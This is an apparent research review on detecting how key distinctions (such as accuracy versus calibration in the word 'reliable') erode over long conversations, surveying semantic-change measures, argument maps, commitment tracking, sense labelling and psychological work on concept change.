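Goworek and Dubossarsky compared the measures on English, German, Swedish, Latin, Spanish, Norwegian and Chinese data, using encoders, which are models that produce embeddings rather than replies. The best encoder was XL-LEXEME, a 2023 model trained to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With its full embeddings, prototype distance had an average correlation of .643 with the annotators' scores, and average pairwise distance had one of .635. SAMD did better than both, and reached .694 when the researchers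 compressed the embeddings to the few dimensions in which the uses varied most. With full embeddings from general multilingual encoders, the correlations were about .40 for the minimum distances and about .35 for the two older measures.

These gains are modest and come from encoders older than the language models of late 2026. For a single session, having a separate value for each direction is probably more useful than a few extra points of correlation. A high early-to-late value means some early uses have no late counterpart, as when a word loses a sense. A high late-to-early value means new kinds of use have appeared. In the historical data, "plane" and "head" had narrowed, while "record" and "graft" had broadened.

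### Finding out what changed

Written definitions can show what a word used to mean and what it means now, which a distance alone does not. In *Definition generation for lexical semantic change detection*, Fedorova, Kutuzov and Scherrer (2024) had a language model write a short definition for every use of a word, giving it the sentence followed by a question such as "What is the definition of plane?" When they converted the definitions into embeddings and took the average pairwise distance, the correlation with the English annotators' judgments was .637, against .514 for embeddings of the word itself from an older encoder, XLM-R. When they instead treated each definition as a separate sense and compared how often it occurred in each period, the best English result was lower, at .565, but this method lets a reader see which senses have appeared or disappeared.

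Their model, a fine-tuned version of mT0, wrote more than 200 different definitions for almost 1,000 uses of "plane". Many were rewordings of each other, so the researchers merged definitions with similar spelling, using a threshold of 50 single-character edits for English. Any two definitions shorter than 50 characters fall within that threshold, whatever they mean. For example, "usually gives the right answer" and "states a confidence that matches its results" could be merged, and the measurement would lose the distinction it was supposed to track.

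When a term appears ten times in a session, a person can read every definition without merging them first. Deciding how much of the conversation to give the model is harder. Given only "it was reliable in the test", the model may well define "reliable" as "dependable", which fits accuracy and calibration equally well. If it gets the whole conversation, it may take the distinction between accuracy and calibration from the early turns and apply it to a late remark that no longer makes it.

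Goworek and Dubossarsky had Gemini 2.5 Pro list a word's dictionary senses, then used these as fixed reference points, describing each use of the word by its distance from each sense. A researcher could adapt this method to a conversation by replacing the dictionary senses with definitions the participants gave near the start, though this is untested. For example, measuring how far each later use of "reliable" was from "usually right" and from "suitably confident" would show the direction in which its meaning was shifting.

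Oda, Takamura and colleagues (2026) use 65 features of experience, such as Vision, Harm and Pleasant, as reference points in *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features*. They found that since the 1910s, "terrific" had become less associated with Harm and Fearful and more associated with Pleasant and Happy. Such features suit emotional and sensory words, but they would probably not distinguish "accuracy" from "calibration".

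*Semantic breadth* is how varied a word's uses are within one period. One simple measure is the average distance between all pairs of uses from that period. Baes and Haslam (2026), in *Threshold-Calibrated Word Sense Disambiguation*, studied 109,940 uses of "schizophrenia" in US news from 1985 to 2025 and found that the word had broadened although the distribution of its senses had not changed. Measuring breadth can therefore detect changes that tracking a list of senses would miss. However, breadth can also fall when a word's senses merge, which can make the word look as if it has become more specialized. In the small example above, the breadth of "reliable" falls from 1 to 0 whether both late uses concern accuracy or both are blends, because the blends resemble each other.

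Some measures score individual uses. In *Quantifying Lexical Semantic Shift via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, Kishino, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2024) give all the uses in a period equal weight and match early uses with similar late ones, but can leave some weight unmatched where nothing similar exists. Unmatched weight gives an early use a negative score, because its sense has become rarer, and a late use a positive score, because its sense has become more common. For "record", the phrase "a team with the third-worst record" scored 0.45, and a 19th-century mention of the "Mosaic record" scored −0.23. The spread of the scores also shows whether a word's meaning has broadened or narrowed. It was wider among the late uses of "record", which had broadened, and among the early uses of "ball", which had narrowed as the sense of a dance became rarer. Both words had 100 uses per period, far more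 than most terms get in a conversation, but even rough scores would show an investigator which sentences to read first.

*Neighbourhood density* is designed to separate generalization from specialization. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, trained separate word embeddings on language-technology papers from before and after researchers began using ChatGPT. They calculated each word's average cosine similarity to its 100 nearest neighbours, ND, and took the difference:

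ΔND = ND(late) − ND(early)

A word's density rises when the word occurs in a narrower range of contexts and falls when the range widens. The density of "ensure" rose as writers used it more often in the specific sense of guaranteeing quality. The density of "utilize" fell slightly, and its meaning moved from using something to the fullest towards simply using it. This is a fair parallel to erosion, because anyone who relied on the narrower meaning has lost a distinction.

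But each of their periods contains about 100 million tokens. Half of a 50,000-token session is 4,000 times smaller, which is far too little text to train embeddings on. Density in this form could still be useful for a large archive of conversations, if the early halves of all the conversations were combined and compared with the combined late halves.

### Following a word or a goal as the text unfolds

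Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, propose tracking how meaning develops within a single utterance. They add the words of a sentence one at a time, recompute an embedding after each addition, and record how it has moved:

D(n) = e(n) − e(n − 1)

Here e(n) is the embedding after n words. The researchers tested the idea on garden-path sentences, which lead a reader into one interpretation and then force another, as in "The horse raced past the barn fell." The embeddings came from RoBERTa, an encoder from 2019. A classifier using the movements of an embedding that represents the whole sentence distinguished garden-path sentences from clear versions about 98.5% of the time. Shuffling the order of the movements reduced accuracy to about 56%. The movements of the first word's embedding alone gave almost the same accuracy as those of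 the whole-sentence embedding.

A researcher could extend this method to a conversation by adding one turn at a time and tracking the embedding of an early use of "reliable". However, Storer and Zimmerman point out that every added word moves the embedding, even if a person would see no change in meaning. Most chat models also process text strictly from left to right, so later text doesn't alter their representation of an earlier word. The method therefore needs a different kind of model. It measures how later text changes the reading of an earlier word, whereas finding erosion requires comparing later uses of the word with earlier ones.

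*Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* introduces the *Intent Drift Score* to detect when a conversation gradually moves away from what the user wanted, even if each step looks correct. The score covers the whole dialogue and combines semantic, structural and temporal signals. Its correlation with human ratings was above 0.82, and it identified drift earlier than BLEU and ROUGE, two older measures based on overlapping words.

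That is a strong result for detecting a lost goal, but the insurance conversation stays on its goal. It stays coherent too, so a coherence score would not detect the slide to "reliable". The Intent Drift Score is also designed to move in only one direction as a dialogue gets longer, so it presumably would not recover if a participant noticed the slide and restored the distinction.

Papers use "drift" for different measurements. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) uses "intent drift" for dialogues in which the user revises the request. Claude Opus 4.7 earned full credit on 59.2% of tasks without revisions, but on only 18.4% in the hardest condition, where the dialogue contained the most outdated information. Extra turns that left the request unchanged reduced performance much less. *Drift No More?* (2025) defines drift as a model's divergence from a reference model that keeps to the goal.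 Neither definition directly measures loss of conceptual precision, because a user can deliberately change a request without losing a distinction, and a model can keep to the goal while using a word imprecisely.

### Which forms of loss leave a trace

In the insurance conversation, where two categories merge, most of these distances can't be calculated. "Calibration" occurs only near the start and "reliable" only near the end, so each word has either no early uses or no late uses, and the formulas would divide by zero. A researcher could pool the early uses of "accuracy" and "calibration" and compare them with the late uses of "reliable". But the researcher would first have to suspect that one word had replaced two, and some of the distance would come from the change of word alone.

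These measures work better for a boundary shift, because the word stays in use. If "error" stops covering misleading omissions, an early sentence about such an omission would have no close match among the late sentences, which would raise the early-to-late minimum distance. Generated definitions might change from "an answer that misleads a customer" to "an answer that states a wrong amount". Both changes would also appear if the participants had no reason to mention omissions again.

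Comparing word meanings or embeddings can miss a dropped qualifier. If "right 90% of the time on routine questions" becomes "right 90% of the time", "right" still means the same thing, and the two versions probably have similar embeddings. Longer passages can also stay highly similar after losing details. A more useful method is to find every repetition of the 90% figure and list the limits stated with it.

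When a general word replaces a specific one, the frequency of each word changes, but their meanings may not. "Problem" was already general before anybody used it in place of "misreads handwritten dates", so its breadth and density may stay the same. Miletić and Falk found many such replacements by comparing how often words occurred in each period, adjusted for the amount of text. "Utilize" had partly replaced "use", and "comprehensive" had partly replaced "good". For a single transcript, a list of specific words that have stopped occurring would be a reasonable substitute for their statistics.

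### Few uses and changing topics

A key term may occur only a handful of times in a session, so its meaning can appear to shift by chance. Umarova, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Current Semantic-change Quantification Methods Struggle with Discovery in the Wild*, give the example of a word that has two equally common senses and occurs once in each period. There is a 50% chance that the senses will differ, even though nothing has changed. In the example with "reliable", if the manager still used the word equally often in both senses, two late uses would both concern accuracy a quarter of the time.

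A permutation test estimates how easily chance could produce a result by shuffling the uses between the two periods many times and counting how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one. With three early and three late uses, there are 20 ways to divide them. Swapping the two groups leaves a symmetric distance unchanged, so at least 2 of the 20 divisions match the real result, and the lowest possible p-value is 0.10. With three early and four late uses, there are 35 divisions, and the groups cannot be swapped because they differ in size, so the minimum falls to 1/35, or about 0.03. A term therefore needs at least seven uses in total for the test to get below the usual 0.05 threshold. It needs more if nearly all of them fall in one half, or if the researcher tests many terms. Uses in a conversation also cluster by topic, so even these figures are optimistic.

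A change of topic can look like a change of meaning. Umarova and colleagues ranked the words in posts from a Liverpool football forum on Reddit, comparing 2011–2013 with 2017, and then asked annotators to check the highest-ranked ones. When they used prototype distance with an older encoder, BERT, only 3 of the top 15 words had really changed meaning, compared with 14 of 15 on the SemEval data. The forum is much closer to a conversation than SemEval's curated historical texts are. Although the forum data was far larger than any session, the researchers still left out words with fewer than 12 uses. They also excluded names, because a name's contexts can change while it still refers to the same person, as when the footballer Fernando Torres left Liverpool for Chelsea.

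Corrections helped on the forum data, but not reliably. A permutation test raised the number of real changes in the top 15 from 3 to 8, and comparing each word with others of similar frequency raised it from 3 to 6. However, the permutation test also ruled out four of the 15 forum changes that the researchers already knew to be large, and on the SemEval data it lowered the number of real changes in the top 15 from 14 to 11.

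Miletić and Falk separated changes in style from changes in topic by holding the topic constant. They had GPT-3.5-turbo improve 3,000 passages from earlier papers and checked which words became more or less common. The words that changed in both the improved passages and the published papers were almost all general vocabulary, so the researchers could attribute those changes to the use of language models, and changes in technical terms to new topics. In a session, the closest equivalent is probably to compare only turns about the same question, because people will talk about calibration differently when discussing test results than when discussing staff training, even if they all understand it the same way.

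A real change in meaning can be an improvement. If "reliable" starts out loose and comes to mean either "accurate and well calibrated" or only "accurate", some early uses will have no late match. The early-to-late distance can be equally high in both cases, but only the first meaning helps with the decision about staff checks. Only someone who knows the decision can tell which change is a loss.

When a word disappears from a transcript, the speakers may still be making the same distinction in other words. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) studied pairs of speakers describing objects to each other, and grouped near-equivalent expressions, such as "the angular piece" and "angled form", into "lexical cores". With this kind of grouping, a change from "calibration" to "calibrated" would not look like a loss. But the method relies on shared content words, so it would not connect "calibration"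 with "how far we can trust its percentages". A current language model could suggest such links, and a person would need to check them.

### Signals worth computing

Four signals seem worth measuring in a single session. None of the studies above tested whether they detect erosion, so the table lists what each could establish if applied carefully.

| Signal | What a positive result can establish |
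|---|---|
| The last use of each term that the participants explicitly contrasted, with equivalent expressions grouped together | The wording of a distinction has dropped out, and roughly when |
| The limits stated each time a key claim recurs | A later version of the claim is broader than the original |
| Early-to-late minimum distance, for terms with at least seven uses spread over both halves | Some early uses have no close late counterpart, and which sentences they are |
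| Generated definitions for every use of a key term | A readable hypothesis about what changed, for a person to check against the transcript |

The definitions take little compute to produce. Fedorova and colleagues needed about two minutes on one graphics processor for 1,000 uses. Average pairwise distance and prototype distance add little to the minimum distances, and neighbourhood density requires far more text. The Intent Drift Score is worth computing if the user's goal may also have been lost.

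For the insurance conversation, the list of last uses would probably be the most informative measure. It would show that "calibration" disappeared after the first few minutes, and that the participants later returned to the question of which answers to check without using the word or an equivalent. That would be a good reason to ask the manager about it before the office adopts the rule.

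## Argument maps and records of commitments

An *argument map* is a diagram of claims and the support or attack relations between them. It can show which claims a decision depends on, whereas tracking individual words can show only that a word such as "calibration" stopped appearing in the conversation. A *commitment record* is a running list of what each participant has asserted, conceded or withdrawn. People used to make both by hand, but language models can now produce them from a transcript.

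### Four ways to record an argument

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into six parts. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with a city's debate about protected bike lanes. The *claim* is that the city should build the lanes. The *grounds* are the evidence, here that streets with such lanes have fewer cyclist injuries. The *warrant* is the often unstated rule that makes the evidence relevant, here that safer infrastructure reduces the risk of crashes. *Backing*, such as safety studies, supports the warrant. A *qualifier* limits the claim, for example to busy urban corridors. A *rebuttal* states when the claim may fail, for example on a street where losing a traffic lane would delay ambulances.

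In the insurance example, the claim is that staff can skip the high-confidence answers, and the grounds are the 90 correct answers out of 100. Nobody states the warrant, which would have to be something like "a system that is usually right also knows when it might be wrong".

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung took a more abstract approach in 1995, recording only which arguments attack which others. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the theory. A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks another, and *admissible* if it also attacks every argument that attacks one of its members. A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set. Suppose argument A is "The system is reliable, so staff can skip its high-confidence answers", and argument B is "It was 99% confident even when it was wrong". B attacks A and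 nothing attacks B, so the only preferred extension contains B alone, and A is rejected. But nobody in the insurance conversation raises B as an objection, so the graph contains only A, and A is accepted.

Issue-based maps, which Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel introduced in 1970, organize a discussion around its questions. Participants open an *issue*, propose *positions* on it, and argue for or against each one. If the manager had opened the issue "Which answers should staff check?" at the start and recorded the poor calibration under it, the point would still have been on the map when the conversation returned to that question an hour later.

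The philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed keeping a *commitment store* for each speaker, a public list of what that speaker has accepted, whatever they privately believe. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version of the idea by Henry Prakken. Speakers add a claim to their list by making it or by conceding it to an opponent, and remove it by retracting it. At the end of the insurance conversation, the manager's list would still include the early statement that accuracy and calibration are separate, because the manager never withdrew it. Anyone reading the list could compare it with the final rule.

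### Mapping "reliable" with and without labels

The table maps the manager's argument twice. The labelled map uses Chalmers's numbered words, with reliable₁ for usually right and reliable₂ for well calibrated.

| | Plain map | Labelled map |
|---|---|---|
| Premise about the system | This system is reliable. | This system is reliable₁. |
| Premise about checking | Staff can skip the high-confidence answers of a reliable system. | Staff can skip the high-confidence answers of a reliable₂ system. |
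| Conclusion | Staff can skip this system's high-confidence answers. | Staff can skip this system's high-confidence answers. |

Two rules for argument maps help find missing premises. Reasoning Lab's *Rabbit Rule* says that every significant term in the conclusion must appear in a premise, just as a rabbit must be in the hat before anyone can pull it out. Reasoning Lab's *Holding Hands* adds that every significant term in a premise must also appear in the conclusion or in another premise.

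The plain map passes both tests. "This system", "staff can skip" and "high-confidence answers" all appear in the premises, and "reliable" links the premises to each other. The labelled map fails the second test, because reliable₁ and reliable₂ each appear only once. To connect them, the manager would need another premise, such as "a system that is reliable₁ is also reliable₂", which the test record shows is false. Reasoning Lab's *Using Rabbit* warns that these rules give clues to a missing premise but do not determine it. The manager might instead write that somebody has tested the confidence scores separately, but the assistant could question that too.

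The labels expose a problem even if the person who adds them misjudges what the speakers meant:

| "This system is reliable" | "…of a reliable system" | Do the premises connect? | Are the premises true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right | Well calibrated | No | Both are true |
| Usually right | Usually right | Yes | The premise about checking is false |
| Well calibrated | Well calibrated | Yes | The premise about the system is false |
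| Well calibrated | Usually right | No | Both are false |

A program can find the gap by comparing text strings if the labels differ, but if they match, someone has to notice the false premise. This is now easier because "the system is well calibrated" contradicts the test record, whereas "the system is reliable" did not.

### Tracing what a decision rests on

He and colleagues built a program that checks whether the conversation still supports a model's next reply. A language model, called the Interpreter, translates each utterance into one or more of eight operations. A separate rule-based engine then updates a map of what supports each claim and whether the claim still stands. The examples below are invented and extend the insurance conversation.

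| Operation | What the engine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Records a claim as active and adds it to the speaker's commitments | "It got 90 of the 100 right." |
| Hypothesize | Records a tentative claim and the claims it rests on | "It could be ready by spring." |
| Support | Adds evidence to what a claim rests on | "The training team is free in March." |
| Undermine | Records an attack and marks the claim as weakened | "Training took longer last time." |
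| Revise | Marks a claim as abandoned | "No, spring is too early." |
| Expand awareness | Adds an idea that nobody had considered | "Staff could check answers by topic." |
| Resolve | Marks a claim as accepted, provided that nobody has attacked it | "Agreed, we check by topic." |
| Question | Adds an open question without asserting anything | "Who will do the checking?" |

To check a reply, the program starts from the record of the reply's claim and follows the links to every record the claim depends on. It accepts the reply only if every record along the way is active or accepted. It can also follow the links backwards from a withdrawn premise to find every conclusion that depended on it. Neither search requires a language model.

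In one scripted scenario, a team chooses software for editing documents together. The team assumes that documents will stay short, people will edit them in bursts, and a plan for long-running documents will remain unconfirmed. When the company confirms the plan, the engine flags the choice of software for review. It does not reopen the team's decision against writing the software from scratch, which was based on a six-week deadline.

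On 64 test cases with correct links supplied, a search that followed the whole chain found exactly the right set of affected claims in all 64, while a search that stopped after one step did so in 13. GPT-4o without the engine also got all 64 right when it saw only the relevant chain, and 61 when it saw the whole case structure of about 51,000 tokens. The engine's main advantages on that task were therefore cost and consistency.

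The researchers used two benchmarks that change facts explicitly. ReviseQA has 930 logic problems, each with seven successive edits, and a model scores at a given depth (number of edits) only if it has answered correctly after every edit so far. FactConsolidation gives a model between 455 and 18,332 numbered facts. Later facts replace 35% to 40% of them, and the model must give current values. Some questions need one fact and others a chain of several. The baselines were the model alone and the model with retrieval, in which software searches the text for passages similar to the question. The table shows the percentage correct for the weakest and strongest of the five models.

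| Model and method | ReviseQA, 2 edits | ReviseQA, 7 edits | One fact | Chain of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B alone | 12.7 | 0.8 | 38.3 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with retrieval | 35.6 | 14.9 | 46.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with the engine | 54.4 | 20.2 | 97.5 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4o alone | 47.6 | 16.1 | 40.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o with retrieval | 50.8 | 24.2 | 95.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o with the engine | 62.8 | 34.8 | 97.8 | 73.8 |

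(GPT-4o alone answered the fact questions only for the shortest list.)

For these results, the engine received each update in structured form. When GPT-4o extracted the updates from raw text instead, accuracy on ReviseQA changed by no more than 2.3 percentage points after two edits and 1.9 after seven. In the same test on FactConsolidation, with three models and the two shorter lists, accuracy changed by no more than 1.5 points.

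The gains were much smaller on BEAM, a set of 20 long conversations on open-ended topics, where GPT-4o extracted everything from raw text. When the conversation had revised something the answer depended on, the engine averaged 0.249 and retrieval averaged 0.202, on a scale from 0 to 1. When nothing relevant had changed, the engine averaged 0.347 and retrieval 0.353.

Translating natural speech into operations was also harder than extracting announced edits. In a scripted 13-turn conversation between engineers, Claude Sonnet 4 chose exactly the right operations 63% of the time with the most helpful prompt, but only 30% on the four turns that changed the standing of a claim or introduced an overlooked idea. Models from late 2026 may well do better, since both Interpreter models are much older.

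A better Interpreter might still miss the problem in the insurance conversation. The review rule depends on "the system is reliable", which depends on 90 correct answers, and all of these records are active. The statement about poor calibration is also active, but nobody has used it to attack anything, so the program would accept the rule. With sense labels, the rule would need a claim that the system is reliable₂. The conversation contains no such claim, and the program treats any claim without a record as unsupported.

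### Maps that people and models edit together

GroundWork, a system by Vink and colleagues, gives users more control over the map. A language model extracts claims, grounds, warrants and the other parts of Toulmin's scheme from a set of documents. This extracted map stays fixed, while the user builds a working map beside it by adding, linking, relabeling or deleting items. The model can only suggest changes, which take effect when the user accepts them.

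A medical scenario that the developers wrote to demonstrate GroundWork resembles the insurance case. A researcher examines the claim that a redesigned cancer drug improves patients' outcomes when added to an existing therapy. The map shows 16 items in favour and four against. The researcher colours the items by source and sees that 12 of the 16 come from studies in mice. In the clinical trial, 27.7% of patients responded to the combination and 36.0% to the existing therapy alone. The case for the drug needs a warrant connecting mice to patients, and because no document states one, GroundWork marks it as inferred. The researcher then limits the claim to mice. The map shows the missing step, but the researcher has to think of sorting the evidence by source.

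The evaluation involved only four professionals, from consulting, product development, law and immunology, who each took part in one session of about an hour. They first described how they work with documents, then watched a guided demonstration and discussed how it related to their work. The study did not compare GroundWork with another tool, so it cannot show whether people who use it notice more conflations. The consultant worried about handing over the organizing because they came to understand documents by working through them by hand. If the consultant is right, a ready-made map could weaken a user's grasp of the distinctions it displays. The demonstrations used Qwen 2.5 14B for extraction and GPT-5.1-nano for interaction, both older and smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

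A model that generates an argument map can make mistakes, and developers often ask another model to check the result. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, compared this practice with a program that applies fixed rules. They used human-made argument graphs of 112 short texts and introduced one defect at a time, such as a missing field, a duplicate identifier, a link to a nonexistent item or a circle of claims supporting each other. Gemini 3.7 Flash checked each graph three times and, depending on the kind of defect, found 96% to 100% of the defects at least once.

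However, the model wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs (9.8%), and it gave different verdicts on identical input for 6.2% of the correct graphs. The rule-based program had neither problem and took about a millisecond per graph, compared with 2.8 seconds for the model. The graphs had only three to ten nodes, far fewer than a long session would produce, so the model's high detection rate may not hold for graphs of that size.

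The most relevant result for sense labels is that the same model made errors in a field whose permitted values the designers had not listed. When it generated details for the graphs, it never broke the rules for fields with a fixed list of values, but it entered invalid argument types for 27 arguments in 24 of the 112 graphs. The rule-based program had no list of types to check these against. A map with no field for the sense of "reliable" has the same gap. If the participants list the permitted senses early on, a program can enforce the list and run the Holding Hands test on every argument, although it still cannot tell whether a label is right.

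### Do models and people notice equivocation?

A model that assigns sense labels has to detect when a word changes meaning during an argument. The closest available test measures a related but different ability, resistance to equivocation. *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoFa, a benchmark with 1,952 factual questions and 19,492 misleading arguments covering ten kinds of fallacy. A model must first answer a question correctly and then not accept a false claim about it presented without a supporting argument. It then receives up to three fallacious arguments for the false claim and answers the question again after each one. The score is the percentage of cases in which it has not switched to the wrong answer by the end.

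| Model | Resistance to equivocation | Average for all ten fallacies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.4 | 59.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.3 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29.4 | 77.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.6 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4 | 79.5 | 84.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.8 | 89.5 |

Equivocation was the most effective fallacy against all three Llama models. The largest resisted it barely better than the smallest, although its average score across all fallacies was 17 points higher. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 did much better. All six models predate those of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current assistant would do.

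LoFa's arguments also differ from erosion. In a published sample, the writer argues that silicon, not oxygen, is the most abundant element in the Earth's crust, and openly proposes to "redefine 'abundance' as structural necessity". A model can detect that proposal and reject it. The manager never proposes a new meaning for "reliable", and the assistant has no reason to suspect a trick, so a model that resists every argument in LoFa could still accept the manager's remark.

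The main evidence that mapping helps people comes from teaching. In *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, Davies, Barnett and van Gelder cite a 2015 meta-analysis by van Gelder, which found that intensive argument-mapping courses raised critical-thinking scores by about 0.8 standard deviations. That gain would move an average student to roughly the 79th percentile of the original group, and it is more than twice the typical gain from standard critical-thinking courses.

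That comparison is between one group of courses and the usual result of another, which is weaker evidence than randomly assigning students to one or the other. Intensive courses may also involve more practice or more motivated students, and the meta-analysis is by a co-author of the chapter that recommends the method. Even if mapping caused the whole gain, the students spent a course learning to build maps themselves, and a manager who glances at a map drawn by an AI assistant may gain much less. A general test of critical thinking also does not measure whether someone keeps two senses of a word apart.

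### When software merges similar claims

Anyone who builds an argument map has to decide when two sentences make the same claim. Keeping every rewording soon makes the map too cluttered to read, but merging nearly equivalent sentences may erase the distinction the map was meant to track.

The commitment tracker in Robinson and colleagues' debate platform shows the danger. Before adding a claim to a speaker's record, it uses a language model to check whether the claim is "already in or semantically similar to" the speaker's existing commitments, and discards the claim if so. The paper also describes this as a check on whether the earlier commitments *entail* (imply) the claim. That is a much stricter standard, because two sentences can be similar even when neither implies the other.

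Suppose the manager's record contains "the system gives reliable answers", and the manager then says, "The system gives reliable confidence scores." A model could easily classify these as similar, and the tracker would then discard the claim about calibration. Readers of the record couldn't tell that the manager had made a second claim, or that it was false.

When the qualified claim comes first, the record can hide a later loss of precision. If the record already contains "right 90% of the time on routine questions", the tracker may discard the later "right 90% of the time" as a repeat. The record would then keep the qualifier while the speakers acted on the broader claim, and a reviewer would wrongly conclude that they were still using the qualifier.

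The tracker was reasonable for its original purpose. Robinson and colleagues wanted to decide who had won each of 192 political debates, and a debate ended when a speaker conceded the opponent's main claim or withdrew their own. Repeated claims did not affect the result. However, a claim repeated in slightly different words is often the most important evidence for monitoring erosion.

Models can miss small omissions even when their task is to find them. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports 69 altered definitions that every model in the study accepted, 62 of which had lost part of the original text or a similar structural element. One definition of "conversational" describes a system in which the interaction between the user and the system resembles human dialogue. The altered version left out "between the user and the system",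 so it also covered two machines talking to each other. The paper suggests that the models used background knowledge to fill in the missing words. A model that fills in missing words when comparing two claims would call them equivalent.

Precision can also be lost before any merging, when a model first turns text into a claim. *Guided Sensemaking* (Bhatia, Parent and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for classroom discussions in which AI agents build issue-based maps. In its example, a student writes that shared documents can be very confusing, "especially spreadsheets with many rows and columns". The agent that draws the map records the claim "Collaborative editing is confusing", which omits the mention of spreadsheets. Another agent asks the student whether the confusion comes from working together or from the type of document, which gives the student a chance to restore the distinction.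 A third agent later merges near-duplicate claims from different students but keeps links to their original posts, so a reader can still check what each student wrote.

Other designs avoid merging altogether. GroundWork can link two claims as similar while keeping both, and He and colleagues' engine gives every assertion its own identifier, even if the wording is identical. That helps with a boundary shift, because two uses of the same sentence can have different labels. But the engine can still lose a distinction when it retires old statements. On the BEAM conversations, a model decided whether each new statement gave a new value for the same attribute as an earlier one. If it did, the engine retired the earlier statement, and it retired 18,696 of 53,222 statements this way. If the model treated "its calibration is poor" and "it is reliable" as successive values of one attribute, reliability,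 the engine would retire the warning about calibration as out of date.

### Sense labels, human checks and agreement

Sense labels are the most direct protection against merging claims that use the same word in different senses. If "reliable₁" and "reliable₂" are different entries in a fixed list, the software can keep claims with different labels separate, however similar their wording. But somebody has to suspect the ambiguity first. The manager explicitly separated accuracy from calibration, so an observer could list both senses within minutes. A distinction that the participants relied on but never stated would have no label, and the software could still merge claims that differ only in that respect.

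A person could approve each merge, as GroundWork's users approve each of the model's suggestions, but a long session contains too many claims for that. The 53,222 statements from BEAM average about 2,700 per conversation. A dependency map can reduce the number of claims to check, because only those that a decision depends on need close attention. For the insurance office's review rule, a person might need to check only three or four sentences.

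A manager reviewing the change who already treats "reliable" as one idea will probably approve merging its senses without hesitation. A reviewer from outside the conversation who has the early definitions at hand is more likely to object, but may also insist on a difference that no longer matters to the decision.

Reviewers can disagree about which sense a speaker meant, so a study of sense labels should have at least two people label the same uses independently. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading if one sense is much more common. Suppose two annotators label 20 uses of "reliable", each marking 18 as "usually right" and two as "well calibrated", and they agree on 18 of the 20. That is 90% agreement, but random labelling in the same proportions would produce 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

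κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators agree on only one of the three uses that either of them linked to calibration, and those three matter most.

Published agreement figures for related tasks vary widely. Shen and colleagues report that their automated annotator was over 95% consistent with five experts in judging whether an argument contained its intended fallacy. Robinson and colleagues found chance-corrected agreement of only 0.19 when people judged which of two debate excerpts was more persuasive. Labelling the sense of a word is probably less subjective than judging persuasiveness, but harder than recognizing a fallacy written on request.

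Disagreement between annotators can also be evidence of lost precision. If they agree about the early uses of "reliable" but not the late ones, the late sentences may no longer show which property the speakers mean, as we would expect if the word's separate meanings had merged. Annotators should therefore be able to mark a use as "unclear" instead of guessing. Several unclear uses in the claims that support an important decision would be a good reason to ask the speakers what they mean.

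## Psychological research on how people's concepts change

A speaker who uses the word "reliable" may no longer distinguish "usually right" from "well calibrated". An annotator who labels each use as one or the other assumes that the speaker still does. Developmental psychologists have a similar problem with young children, who sometimes use one concept where adults use two, and have developed ways to recognize when this happens.

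### Two concepts from one, and one from two

*Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults* (Carey, 1988) describes how concepts split and join. *Differentiation* turns one concept into two. In the 17th century, the Academy of Florence, the first group to study heat systematically, used a single "degree of heat" that sometimes meant temperature and sometimes the amount of heat. Joseph Black separated the two in the 18th century. Mixing a cup of water at 80°F with a cup at 100°F adds the amounts of heat but averages the temperatures, giving 90°F.

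*Coalescence* turns two concepts into one. Preschool children think of animals as things that act and of plants as inactive, like rocks. By about age ten, they have joined animals and plants in the concept of a living thing. Galileo similarly dropped Aristotle's distinction between natural and violent motion. Both changes were improvements rather than losses of precision.

Some missing distinctions are also less serious than others. A two-year-old who can't tell collies from poodles may still have a concept of a dog that works much like an adult's, but modern physics has no use for the Florentine concept that combined heat and temperature. Replacing "it misreads handwritten dates" with "it has some data problems" is like the dog case, because the general description is still sound. Using "reliable" to mean partly accuracy and partly calibration is closer to the Florentine case.

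Carey, following the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, warns against translating such a concept piece by piece. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release, wrote about "dephlogisticated air". A modern translator could put "oxygen" in some places and "oxygen-enriched air" in others. Each sentence would refer to the right gas, but readers couldn't see why the chemists used one term for both. Sense labels can likewise make the end of a transcript look more precise than the speakers were.

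### How to recognize a merged concept

Suppose the insurance manager now infers good calibration from high accuracy. Carey's analysis suggests several possible causes: the manager may have merged the two concepts, may have lost the concept of calibration, or may still have both but wrongly believe that they always go together. The table applies these possibilities to a system that is accurate but badly calibrated. A researcher asks the manager whether the system's confidence matches its results, first showing only the accuracy figure and then adding the confidence figures.

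| State of the manager's concepts | Answer from accuracy alone | Answer with the confidence figures |
|---|---|---|
| Both concepts intact | "I can't tell yet" | "No" |
| Both intact, but a false belief that they go together | "Yes" | "No", probably with surprise |
| Calibration missing | "Yes" | "Yes, it's usually right" |
| One merged concept | Depends on what came up last | Depends on what came up last |

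A counterexample is enough to correct a manager who holds the false belief, but it may not help one who has merged calibration with another concept, because that manager has no separate idea of calibration for it to contradict.

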